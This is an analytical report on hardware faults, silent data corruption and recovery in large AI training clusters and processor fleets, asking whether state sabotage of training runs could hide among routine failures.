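# Silent data corruption and fault tolerance in large AI training runs as limits on hardware sabotage

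## Hardware faults in a training run, and the question of sabotage

Companies train the largest AI models on clusters of tens of thousands of chips, which work on a single job for weeks or months. At that scale, hardware fails constantly. Some chips crash, some slow down, and a few keep running at full speed but produce wrong results. When hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error, engineers call it silent data corruption (SDC). Fault tolerance refers to the methods that let a run survive these failures, such as saving copies of the model or checking one chip's arithmetic against another's.

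Engineers built these defences to handle accidents. If a rival state tampered with the chips in a frontier training run, meaning one that aims to produce the most capable model yet, the chance of detection and the harm done would depend a good deal on how training works and how it ordinarily goes wrong. This matters for policy because *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) counts covert damage to training runs among the threats states might use to deter each other's AI projects.

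### One training step

A model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time. Large runs keep several copies of the model, known as data-parallel replicas, and feed each one different text. In the forward pass a replica predicts the text, and a formula condenses its errors into a single number, the loss. In the backward pass the replica works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and that list of sensitivities is the gradient. The replicas then average their gradients, and all of them make the same update:

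w_new = w_old − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

Here w is one weight, g_i is the gradient that replica i computed for it, N is the number of replicas, and η is a small number that sets how far the weight moves. Real runs use a somewhat more complex rule that also uses past gradients, but the averaging is the same. The cycle then repeats with the next batch of text.

A frontier model does not fit on one chip, so each replica is a small cluster of chips. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) lists a configuration of Meta's Llama 3 with 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), split into 128 replicas of 128 chips each. The chips within a replica pass partial results to one another many times per step.

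No replica can update its weights until the gradients from all replicas have been averaged, so each step takes as long as the slowest replica. Operators could in principle let the fast replicas run ahead, or drop late gradients, but Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* that few do, for fear of hurting the model's accuracy. Averaging also spreads a wrong number from one chip to every replica, and as Wang points out, the result no longer shows where the number came from.

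### Three ways a fault can show

A **fail-stop fault** halts the job, so the operator knows that something broke. Suppose the link between one server and its network switch dies. The chips behind it drop out of the averaging, the others wait, a timer runs out and training stops. The operator swaps in a hot spare (a working server kept idle as a replacement) and restarts the run from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimizer state. With hourly checkpoints, the run has to repeat half an hour of work on average after a crash. Diagnosis adds to the delay and can take longer than the repeated work, because it is not always clear which machine stalled first.

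These crashes are frequent because large clusters have so many components. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for such clusters, repeats an estimate that assumes each link lasts five years on average, or about 43,800 hours. With 100,000 GPUs and one link per GPU, the first failure should come after 43,800 / 100,000 = 0.44 hours, or about 26 minutes.

A **straggler** is a chip or server that still works but runs slowly and holds up the others. *Guard* (2026) describes a GPU whose clock speed fell from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz as it warmed from 50°C to 77°C. If the whole training step scaled with clock speed, that one chip would stretch a ten-second step to fourteen seconds for the entire cluster, even in a cluster of 16,384 chips. The actual delay would be smaller, because part of every step is spent moving data.

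**Silent data corruption** leaves the job running at its normal pace with a wrong number in it. How wrong depends on which bit of the number flipped. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, one bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent E, and seven hold a fraction M. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128).

If the correct gradient for some weight is 0.0078125, or 2^−7, then E is 120 (01111000 in binary) and M is zero. The exponent bits are numbered from 0 at the right to 7 at the left. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. The table applies this rule to one replica out of 128, assuming the other 127 hold the correct value.

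| Flipped bit | Value on the faulty replica | Effect on the average of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.00787 (0.8% too high) | 0.006% too high |
| Exponent bit 3, from 1 to 0 | 0.0000305 (256 times too small) | 0.8% too low |
| Exponent bit 2, from 0 to 1 | 0.125 (16 times too large) | 12% too high |
| Exponent bit 7, from 0 to 1 | 2.7 × 10^36 | 2.1 × 10^34 |

Averaging divides a lone error by the number of replicas. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why training tolerates many faults. Averaging works well for the errors in the first three rows, but the error in the fourth is too large for it to help. An error that large tends to be easier to detect, because it can make the training loss jump or turn later results into "not a number" (NaN), the code for a calculation with no valid answer, and most training software checks for that.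 By contrast, a 12% error in one weight's gradient on one step would not show on any graph an engineer looks at.

Real defects cause more varied errors than a single flipped bit. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU from ByteDance's clusters. The chip nearly always returned the right answer, −8.58 × 10^20, but on rare occasions it returned something close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

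### What error-correcting code covers

Computers guard against flipped bits in memory with error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra bits beside each piece of data, calculated from the data itself. When the chip reads the data back, it repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that a bit has changed. The common versions can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Network links have similar checks (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*).

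These protections cover a number between when it is written and when it is read, but they mostly don't cover the arithmetic that produces it. If a multiplier inside the chip outputs 0.125 when the correct answer is 0.0078, memory stores 0.125 with extra bits computed from 0.125, and every later check passes. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, found this kind of corruption. It did not come from memory, and it had no correlation with the count of ECC errors. Temperatures and clock speeds also looked normal, so the only way to catch such a chip was to check its answers.

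### What a saboteur would gain from each

A saboteur who wants to pass for bad luck has to imitate one of these faults, and they are worth quite different things.

Sabotage that imitates crashes delays a run. It requires comparatively little access, because anything that stops a component will do. But crashes are the faults operators handle best. A crash sets off an alarm, and the standard response of replacing the part and restarting removes a tampered component as readily as a worn one. To delay a run by more than a few hours, the saboteur has to keep causing crashes, and each one gives someone another chance to inspect the hardware.

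A saboteur who imitates stragglers slows the job, and this is easier to pass off as innocent. Lin and colleagues examined five months of training jobs at ByteDance and found that stragglers made 42.5% of them at least 10% slower. Most of the causes they traced were unrelated to broken hardware, such as work divided unevenly between chips, text sequences of unequal length, and pauses while software freed memory. An operator who sees a job running 10% slow therefore has several innocent explanations to check first. Some operators may not notice the slowdown at all. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on 504 GPUs, reports that the cluster did not log the speed of each step, so staff spotted slow servers only by comparing one session with another. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 500 GPUs whose steps were consistently too slow, so alarms triggered by sudden changes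 could not detect the problem. Closer tracing eventually led to two machines with faulty internal links. To keep a job slow, a saboteur needs lasting control over some part of the machine or its surroundings. Operators can defend against this by knowing how fast the job should run and comparing each machine's speed with that of its peers.

A saboteur who imitated silent corruption could make the model worse, which would be the saboteur's biggest gain but also the hardest to achieve. It would require reaching the chip or the software just above it and causing errors that tests miss. Meta wrote in July 2025 that visible faults stop a cluster, while silent ones create an "illusion of progress" that can last for weeks or months. Finding the culprit does not remove the errors already in the weights and checkpoints, so the operator must go back to the last clean checkpoint, if anyone can identify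 it, and discard all training since.

Random arithmetic errors are a poor means of sabotage. Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent GPU defects in 7,664 small training runs. Depending on the number format, 57–76% of the runs produced a model whose prediction error was within 1% of the fault-free result. Many of the others crashed, which is easy to notice. Only a minority of runs finished with a worse model. The models were tiny by current standards (at most 355 million parameters, on 16 GPUs), so the percentages should not be applied to a frontier run. The simulations also assumed a single random defect at a time, whereas a saboteur could cause several and choose where they occur.

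### Random faults and deliberate ones

Accidental faults are mostly independent. Wang cites ByteDance's experience that a job on 9,600 GPUs typically has one or two faulty servers, and that several servers almost never fail at once. Much of fault tolerance relies on this independence. Wang's system, for example, has replicas repeat the same work and treats whichever one disagrees with the majority as faulty.

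Such a vote is unlikely to fail as long as the faults are accidental. Meta puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. If three chips check each other and each is defective with independent probability p = 0.001, the chance that two or more are defective is about 3p², or three in a million. In a group of 128 chips, the chance of a faulty majority is negligible. But if someone has altered every chip in a group in the same way, they all produce the same wrong answer, and it passes the vote. Wang acknowledges that corruption common to all the peers goes undetected, as does a slowdown that affects the whole fleet equally.

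A saboteur can also choose when a fault occurs, whereas accidents happen regardless of the training schedule. The saboteur could cause a fault in the final weeks before a deadline, or cause another just as the operator has finished recovering from the last one. Timing can affect the damage as well as the inconvenience. In simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, defects that appeared early in training did more harm than those that appeared late.

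But if ten servers fail in one night, an engineer will start looking for a common cause. Operators have already learned to absorb faults that are scattered and independent enough to look natural, so a saboteur would have to coordinate faults to defeat the defences, which makes them look less natural. The saboteur might be able to hide the coordination behind a shared cause that looks innocent, such as a bad production batch or a software bug, because engineers also encounter those without sabotage.

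### Two hypotheses

Two opposing views follow from all this, and the real cases can be held against them.

The hiding hypothesis holds that routine failures conceal sabotage, because engineers who see faults every day repair each new one without investigating it. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar problem at ByteDance that involved no saboteur. When a run crashed strangely or the loss jumped, engineers blamed the software first and often spent days or weeks looking for a bug that did not exist. They suspected the hardware only after running out of other ideas. Engineers this slow to suspect hardware will take even longer to suspect sabotage.

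The cancelling hypothesis holds that systems built to handle routine hardware failures also defeat sabotage. A checkpoint restores the run regardless of what stopped it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that, on small models, repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious could largely undo the effect of a corrupted one. ByteDance now uses deterministic replay, which runs the same step again under conditions where healthy hardware must give bit-for-bit the same result. It removes chips that fail this comparison without needing to know why they failed.

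The hiding and cancelling hypotheses can both be partly true, because the first is about the cause of a fault and the second is about its effect. An operator might discard a tampered GPU as defective, resume training within the hour, and never learn that anyone had touched it. The sabotage would then go undetected but do almost no harm. A saboteur needs to do large and lasting harm. If the hiding hypothesis is right about that kind of harm, there should be cases in which competent people watched the damage for months and blamed something else. If the cancelling hypothesis is right, there should be cases in which ordinary checks removed the bad part within hours or days, without anyone suspecting sabotage.

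## Meta's training clusters: how often they fail and how runs recover

Both hypotheses depend on how often a large run fails without any known interference and how much time it loses to each failure. Much of the best public evidence comes from Meta, which has published figures for a large training run in 2024, two research clusters, and Prometheus, the cluster behind its newest models.

### The Llama 3 run

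Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times during 54 days of the run. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected, so the mean time between failures was 3.1 hours.

| Cause | Unexpected stops | Share of 419 |
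|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU cooling contact or temperature sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
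| Everything else | 16 | 3.8% |

The shares above are calculated from the counts. Meta's table lists 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which does not match 148 out of 419. This error seems to carry over into the paper's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of unexpected stops, whereas the counts give 64%.

Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble, but its other accounts give lower figures. In a 2025 post, Meta says hardware caused over 66% of Llama 3's interruptions. *Resilient AI*, a set of slides by Meta vice president Rabinovitsj, gives 55.4% for AI clusters. The definitions probably differ, and evidently even one company does not always draw the same line between hardware failures and other failures.

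The six cases of silent data corruption amount to one every nine days. Six is a minimum, because it includes only corruption that someone noticed and that stopped the job. ByteDance's later tests of its own GPUs give a better idea of how common the problem is.

Despite these stops, the run's effective training time was above 90%, so less than a tenth of the elapsed time went to failures, restarts and repeated work. If that holds for those 54 days, Meta lost at most 130 hours to 466 stops, or at most about 17 minutes per stop on average. Software handled nearly all of the stops, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

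This mildly supports the hiding hypothesis, because a crash that a script repairs in a quarter of an hour gets little human attention at the time. But Meta's software also logged every exchange of data between chips and how long it took, and the company listed the cause of only seven of the 419 stops as unknown. Still, the label "faulty GPU" identifies which part failed but not why, so a GPU that someone had tampered with would probably have been counted among the same 148.

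### How failure rates grow and swing

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 months of data from two Meta clusters, one with about 16,000 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs and the other with about 8,000. Many researchers shared the clusters, running 4 million jobs that ranged from a single GPU to more than 4,000. On the larger cluster, hardware failures hit only 0.2% of jobs, but these tended to be large, so the failures affected 18.7% of all GPU running time.

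If servers fail independently, each at a rate of r failures per day, then a job that needs n servers fails n × r times a day, and

mean time between failures = 1 / (n × r).

On the larger cluster, the failure rate r was 6.5 per 1,000 server-days. A job on 16,384 GPUs occupies 2,048 servers of eight GPUs each, so it should fail about 13 times a day, or every 1.8 hours. Kokolis and colleagues measured failure times for jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs and used this formula to project them for larger jobs.

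| GPUs in the job | Mean time between failures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47.7 days | Measured |
| 1,024 | 7.9 hours | Measured |
| About 4,000 | Around 10 hours | Measured |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | Projected |
| 131,072 | 0.23 hours (14 minutes) | Projected |

The measured values do not fit together well. A job on 1,024 GPUs should run longer before failing than one on 4,000, and the formula gives 29 hours for it, but the measured value is 7.9. According to the paper, the formula closely matches the measurements for jobs of 4 to 512 servers, so the 7.9-hour figure may be an error or reflect something unusual about jobs of that size. The overall failure rate per server is safer to rely on.

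The Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs, so it can be checked against the projection. It went 3.1 hours between failures, longer than the projected 1.8. At the smaller research cluster's lower rate of 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days, a job of the same size would fail every 5.0 hours. The Llama 3 figure therefore falls between the two, though the run used a different generation of chip. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training an open model on 480 GPUs, reports hardware trouble almost every week. One failure a week on 60 servers is 2.4 per 1,000 server-days, which is also within this range.

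Monthly failure rates varied widely around these averages. On the larger research cluster, they ranged from about 2.5 to about 17.5 per 1,000 server-days. A job the size of Llama 3's would fail every 4.7 hours at the lowest rate and every 40 minutes at the highest. A bug in a driver (the software that operates the GPU) was the main cause in late 2023, and in the summer of 2024 a handful of servers with bad network links raised the rate on both clusters. Sometimes the rate rose because Meta had added a new health check, which exposed faults that had probably already existed. An operator who saw failures triple in a month would have several ordinary explanations to check before considering sabotage.

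### From crash to restart

Recovery begins with detecting the failure, which is harder when the hardware returns no error code, as often happens. During the Llama 3 run, failures in NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between neighbouring GPUs, tended to leave a GPU waiting for data without any error. Meta's software watched for such stalls and stopped the job when one lasted too long.

A chip that reports a timeout may be working normally. Kokolis and colleagues explain that it may be waiting for another chip that is stuck loading data or whose server has crashed. To narrow down the cause, the research clusters ran deliberately overlapping health checks on every server every five minutes. In 57% of cases where the connection between a GPU and its server failed, the GPU did not log the corresponding error, so a separate check had to catch it. Many failures still had no identified cause, often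 because the whole server had stopped responding.

The checks that triggered immediate removal looked for problems such as unreachable GPUs, broken links and memory errors that ECC could not correct. None tested whether a GPU's arithmetic was right, so a GPU that responded normally but computed wrongly would have passed.

The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to servers, then takes the bad server out of use until it passes every check. If this step fails, the job can land on the same broken machine again, and repeated retries can make a single fault far more damaging than usual. Kokolis and colleagues saw one job on 1,024 GPUs fail and restart 35 times. Because the job had high priority, its restarts pushed other jobs off the cluster 548 times.

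The job now needs a replacement server. The K2 team kept four spares alongside the 60 servers in use, so it could swap one in and relaunch immediately. Without spares, the job has to wait. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the team training Salamandra, another family of open language models, had to resubmit its job by hand after each interruption. Once other users had joined the cluster, the job also waited in the queue until enough servers were free.

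Finally, the servers load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps lost in the crash. The GPUs are busy during this stage, but the model makes no progress. The PyTorch project, whose software Meta uses for training, therefore defines effective training time as the share of elapsed time spent on new data.

### How often to save

How much work a crash wipes out depends on how recently the operator saved a checkpoint. Saving often means repeating less, but each save can hold up training. Let C be the time one checkpoint costs, T the interval between checkpoints, and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share C/T of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval, so it destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The total share lost is

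loss = C/T + T/(2M).

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM).

Putting this interval back into the formula gives a minimum loss of √(2C/M).

For Llama 3, M was 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. If a checkpoint took one minute, the best interval would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. A restart that takes R minutes adds R/M to the loss. This term does not depend on T, so the best interval stays the same. The table uses a restart time of ten minutes, which is an illustrative figure and not one Meta reported for the run.

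| Cost of one checkpoint | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeating | Lost including restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3.0% | 8.4% |

Meta reported over 90% effective training time, which is consistent with the second row but not the first. Unless the simple model is badly off, saving each checkpoint must have paused the Llama 3 run for well under a minute. The paper says that Meta worked to shorten both checkpointing and startup.

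When a checkpoint takes five seconds to save, an extra crash wastes about 13 minutes, ten on the restart and just under three, on average, on repeated work. Faster saving can't reduce this much further, because most of the lost time is the restart. Larger clusters lose more time because they fail more often. Kokolis and colleagues project 14 minutes between failures for 131,072 GPUs, so a job with ten-minute restarts would spend ten minutes restarting for every 14 it ran. A cluster that large has to avoid stopping the whole job whenever one chip fails.

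### Prometheus

Meta is building such a cluster in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 post on Meta's engineering blog, describes the first phase, which Meta has used to train its Muse models. The company wants to expand the site to about a million accelerators (GPUs and similar chips).

According to the post's figures, as reported by the Russian technology news site ServerNews, Prometheus had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 accelerators in the first phase. Over the following year, Meta cut this by 99%, to about 11, and it is aiming for two. An interruption here is almost any fault that forces work to stop and return to the last checkpoint, so it doesn't always mean that a chip failed.

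Eight thousand GPUs fill 1,000 of the older eight-GPU servers, so these figures are on the same scale as the failure rates per 1,000 server-days above.

| Cluster | Interruptions per day per 8,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Smaller research cluster | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 run, unexpected stops | 3.8 |
| Larger research cluster | 6.5 on average, from about 2.5 to 17.5 |
| Prometheus, at first | About 1,000 |
| Prometheus, a year later | About 11 |
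| Prometheus, target | 2 |

The rows count failures somewhat differently. The research-cluster figures leave out failures that Meta could not link to hardware, while the Llama 3 figure includes software bugs, so a twofold or threefold difference between rows means little. But no difference in definitions explains the initial figure for Prometheus. At that rate, a single job on 8,000 chips would have stopped every 86 seconds, too often to make any progress, so the figure presumably adds up interruptions across many smaller jobs.

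Part of the difficulty came from the new hardware. NVLink joined eight GPUs in Meta's H100 servers, but in Prometheus it joins 72 into a group called an NVLink domain. Each domain contains 5,184 signal connections, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, an article in the German technology press. Even a slight loss of signal quality can make these connections repeatedly drop and reconnect. Meta responded by monitoring them continuously and stress-testing systems before putting them into service (burn-in).

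Meta also now keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each domain as hot spares, so only 64 work at any one time. Previously, one failed GPU could interrupt training on the whole rack. Now a spare in the same domain takes over, and training still stops briefly but resumes much sooner. At 11 interruptions a day per 8,000 chips, a domain has one about every ten days. Even if each interruption used up a spare and nobody repaired anything, the eight spares would last nearly three months.

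Keeping spares leaves 11% of the chips idle. Meta reports that useful work made up over 85% of computing time during the initial training of Muse Wonder, its latest model, and over 90% during reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and error. If the 85% figure excludes the idle spares, useful work took up closer to 76% of installed capacity.

The other change lets training continue when a fault hits one data-parallel replica. Prometheus isolates that replica, and the others repeat the current step and carry on. In a run with 128 replicas, losing one for ten minutes removes less than 1% of the computing power for that time. That is like stopping the entire run for about five seconds, plus the repeated step. Under the older approach, the same fault would have stopped all 128 replicas for ten minutes.

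### What crashing machines would achieve

The simplest kind of sabotage is to crash the run. By these figures, each extra crash would have delayed the Llama 3 run by at most about 17 minutes, so a saboteur would have needed around 600 crashes to delay it by a week. That is more than the run had from every other cause in 54 days. On a system like Prometheus, a crash confined to one replica would cause far less delay. The cancelling hypothesis therefore looks right for this kind of sabotage.

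A saboteur could be more effective by attacking something the machines share. The Llama 3 cluster, for instance, received firmware and operating-system upgrades during the run. Someone able to tamper with an upgrade could reach thousands of servers without physical access to any of them, and spares would not help if they had received the same upgrade. But this requires access to the operator's or a supplier's software, and the failures would begin soon after a known change. The driver bug on the research cluster caused a similar problem by accident, and was the main source of job failures there for a time until it was fixed. Trying each upgrade on a few servers first would limit the damage from both sabotage and accidental bugs.

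The hiding hypothesis is more plausible on a new cluster. According to Rabinovitsj's slides, Meta, as an early adopter of new hardware, "saw more early failures", and the Salamandra team also expected more faulty GPUs because its cluster was brand new. Companies do not wait for these problems to pass before they start training, and Salamandra's training began before its cluster had formally entered service. Ten extra interruptions a day per 8,000 chips would have raised the total by 1% in the first phase of Prometheus, but would have almost doubled it a year later.

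But deliberate crashes are easiest to hide on a cluster that already stops constantly, where a few more stops change little. Engineers on such a cluster are also busy testing and replacing whatever fails. Meta removed about 99% of the interruptions within a year, and a tampered cable or GPU that kept causing trouble would have had a good chance of being replaced in the process.

A more patient saboteur might try to prolong the early period. If engineers had to spend an extra month tracing intermittent faults in connectors or cables, the whole cluster would be late, a much longer delay than repeated 17-minute stops would cause. The saboteur would need access to the supply chain before delivery, and the faults would have to survive burn-in and continuous monitoring of the links. No public evidence suggests that anyone has tried this at Prometheus, and the ordinary problems of new hardware seem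 enough to explain its early record. However, sabotage would be hard to distinguish from those problems using failure counts alone.

Tight coupling between GPUs remains the main weakness in all these systems. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Goodput in Large-Scale LLM Training with Nonuniform Tensor Parallelism* explains that the GPUs in a domain typically split each layer of the model between them, so a delay on one can hold up the rest. A domain now has nine times as many GPUs as it did in the H100 servers, so one fault can stop nine times as many chips. NVIDIA describes an experimental method that lets a domain continue with fewer GPUs at slightly reduced speed, but for now operators mostly rely on spares or drop the affected replica.

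A domain's eight spare GPUs sit alongside its 64 working ones, so a power or cooling failure that takes out the working GPUs will probably take out the spares too. According to Hardwareluxx, Meta can then restart the replica on other hardware if enough is free. To cause more than a brief stop, a saboteur would therefore have to disable many domains at once, or the network or power supply that connects them. An outage on that scale would be very hard to pass off as a routine chip failure.

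## Faulty processor cores at Meta, Google and Alibaba

Operators notice crashes quickly, but they took much longer to learn that a processor can run at full speed for months while getting some of its arithmetic wrong. They first found this in CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most data-centre software, and Meta, Google and Alibaba published their findings between 2021 and 2023. The failure rates in these early studies cannot simply be applied to the GPUs that train large models, but the studies show how engineers came to suspect the hardware and why operators now test whole fleets for wrong answers.

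### Meta's missing files

Meta's case, published in 2021, began with files that disappeared from a database. Meta keeps many files compressed and unpacks them when a program needs them. Before unpacking a file, the software calculated its size and skipped the file if the result was zero. One machine occasionally got zero for files that were not empty, so those files never reached the database. No log recorded an error because the machine had not detected one.

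The engineers traced the data loss from the software back to the machine. The failure was intermittent even there, because the program spread its work over many cores, the separate processing units on a CPU. When they ran the program on one core at a time, it failed consistently on core 59. The size calculation raised one number to the power of another and dropped the fraction, and core 59 got the power wrong only for some numbers.

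| Calculation | Correct answer | Answer from core 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1^52 | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1^53 | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1^107 | 26,854 | 32,809 |

A test that happened to use 1.1^52 would have passed this core as healthy.

To find the faulty instructions, the engineers recovered the machine code that the core had executed, about 430,000 lines, and reduced it to 60 lines that still produced the error. Meta says that tracing an error of this kind can take months of engineering time. The resulting short test needed few resources to run on every machine, and Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) reports that it exposed more faulty machines.

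The investigation began only because someone noticed that files were missing. Corrupted weights in a training run would not stand out in this way, because nobody knows in advance what the weights should be.

### Google's mercurial cores

At Google, a large data-analysis job began to give wrong answers after an engineer changed a low-level software library. The change was correct, but it made servers use certain rare instructions more heavily, and a few servers executed those instructions wrongly. Undoing the change would have stopped most of the errors, seemingly confirming that the software was to blame.

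In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) call such cores "mercurial". Typically only one core on a chip is faulty. Its errors can depend on the instruction, data, temperature and clock frequency, and some cores unexpectedly fail more often at lower frequencies. A core can also pass every test at installation and become faulty long afterwards. Further testing confirmed faults in only about half of the cores that Google's staff suspected. The rest were a mix of healthy cores and cores with faults that nobody could reproduce.

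One of Google's cores made an encryption error that cancelled itself out. Let E and D be correct encryption and decryption, and E′ and D′ the versions that the faulty core computed. For a piece of data x,

D′(E′(x)) = x, but D(E′(x)) ≠ x.

If the faulty core encrypted a file and then decrypted it, the file came back intact, but any other core that decrypted it got gibberish. Repeating a calculation on the same core can therefore confirm a wrong answer, so a reliable check needs different hardware. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Orthrus, a system for data-centre software that sets some cores aside to check the results of others. It caught 87% of corruptions with one checking core and 96% with four, but the researchers injected these errors themselves, and real defects may be harder to catch.

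### Alibaba's count

*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact failure rate for Alibaba Cloud's CPUs, which Google and Meta did not do for theirs in 2021. Over 32 months, Alibaba tested more than a million CPUs in 28 data centres, using 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer. It found 3.61 faulty CPUs per 10,000, and the manufacturer confirmed that they were faulty.

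| Stage of testing | Faulty CPUs found per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| Delivery to the data centre | 0.180 |
| System reinstallation, just before service | 2.306 |
| Regular tests in service | 0.348 |
| Total | 3.61 |

Nearly three quarters of the faulty chips were found only at the third stage or later. Some had also passed several rounds of regular tests. Either the earlier tests missed the defects or the defects developed later, so passing one test is weak evidence that a chip is reliable.

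Wang and colleagues then studied 27 of the faulty chips in detail and found that heat explained several puzzling results. One chip got a particular test wrong only above 59°C, which is well within its normal range. It idled at about 45°C, and days of testing below that 59°C threshold produced no errors. On another chip, a bad core failed only while the other cores were busy, because they all shared cooling. A third chip failed less often after Alibaba updated its testing software, because the new version was more efficient and the chip ran cooler.

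The faulty chips failed at rates ranging from about once in 100 minutes to hundreds of times a minute, and the rate exceeded once a minute in roughly half the combinations of chip and test. One faulty processor caused a service to report 26 invalid-data errors in four and a half hours. In another case, a storage program kept reporting that customers' data did not match its checksum, a short code calculated from the data to reveal damage. After weeks of debugging, Alibaba's engineers traced the mismatches to a processor that was miscalculating the checksums.

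Of the errors in 64-bit floating-point numbers, 99.9% changed the value by less than 0.02%, because the flipped bits fell mostly in the long fraction and rarely in the exponent. Training in bfloat16 would lack this protection, because the format has only seven fraction bits and flipping any one of them changes the value by between 0.4% and 50%.

### Why the rates differ

| Operator and year | Published rate | What it counts |
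|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines" | Cores, per machine |
| Meta, 2021 | Hundreds of CPUs in hundreds of thousands of machines | CPUs, per machine |
| Alibaba, 2023 | 3.61 per 10,000, or 1 in 2,770 | Confirmed faulty CPUs, per CPU tested |
| Meta, 2025 | About 1 in 1,000 | Faults, per device |

Meta's and Google's figures are order-of-magnitude rates per machine, while Alibaba's is per processor. Many servers hold two CPUs. If all of Alibaba's did, one faulty CPU in 2,770 would mean about one affected server in 1,400, which is close to what Google and Meta describe. But Alibaba caught 90% of its faulty chips before they entered service. Counting only those found in regular tests gives one CPU in about 28,700, a tenth of the study's overall rate.

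Fault rates also varied by CPU design. Among the nine designs in Alibaba's fleet, they ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 processors, a more than hundredfold difference, and newer designs were not more reliable. A company that had bought mostly one design could therefore report a very different average even if its tests were equally good.

Differences in testing also affect the published rates. Wang and colleagues found that about half of their faulty chips had defects on every core, which Google had considered rare. They suspect that their test programs were better at finding faults in how cores share data. A newer method, ITHICA, checks individual instructions as a program runs, so almost any program can serve as a test. On more than 3,000 servers, it found 39% more defective machines than the checks already built into the same test programs, according to the abstract published by Semiconductor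 Engineering (2026). This suggests that past screening missed many defects, so all the published rates are best read as minimums for the chips that each company tested.

SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, rounds the disclosures from all three companies to about one CPU in 1,000, nearly three times the rate Alibaba measured. Meta's 2025 figure is also one in 1,000, but it is for AI hardware. Meta compares it with the rate of soft errors, temporary bit flips caused by things like cosmic rays, which it puts at one per million devices. It attributes the thousandfold increase to the denser silicon in AI accelerators, but does not say what period its count covers or which tests it used. One in 1,000 is a reasonable working number for AI hardware, but nobody has published a count as careful as Alibaba's to support it.

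For a run on 16,384 chips, a defect rate of one in a thousand would mean about 16 defective chips. Alibaba's overall rate would mean about six, and its in-service rate probably one or none. An operator should therefore expect from zero to a couple of dozen defective chips even without sabotage, so one or two tampered chips would not stand out in the count.

### Screening the fleet

Manufacturers test their chips only briefly. Meta (2022) describes a few hours of testing at the chip's vendor and, at best, a couple of days at the company that assembles the server. Operators have had to add their own tests and keep repeating them. Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues (2021) explain in *SiliFuzz* that chips wear out individually, so each core needs repeated testing over its life, whereas a software bug needs fixing only once for everyone. Their system at Google uses CPU simulators to help generate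 many small test programs, then runs them on the real chips.

Meta uses three methods to find faulty cores. Fleetscanner tests servers while they are down for maintenance and covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs shorter tests, lasting milliseconds to seconds, during a server's normal work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for cores on which programs hit errors unusually often, without running any tests. Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

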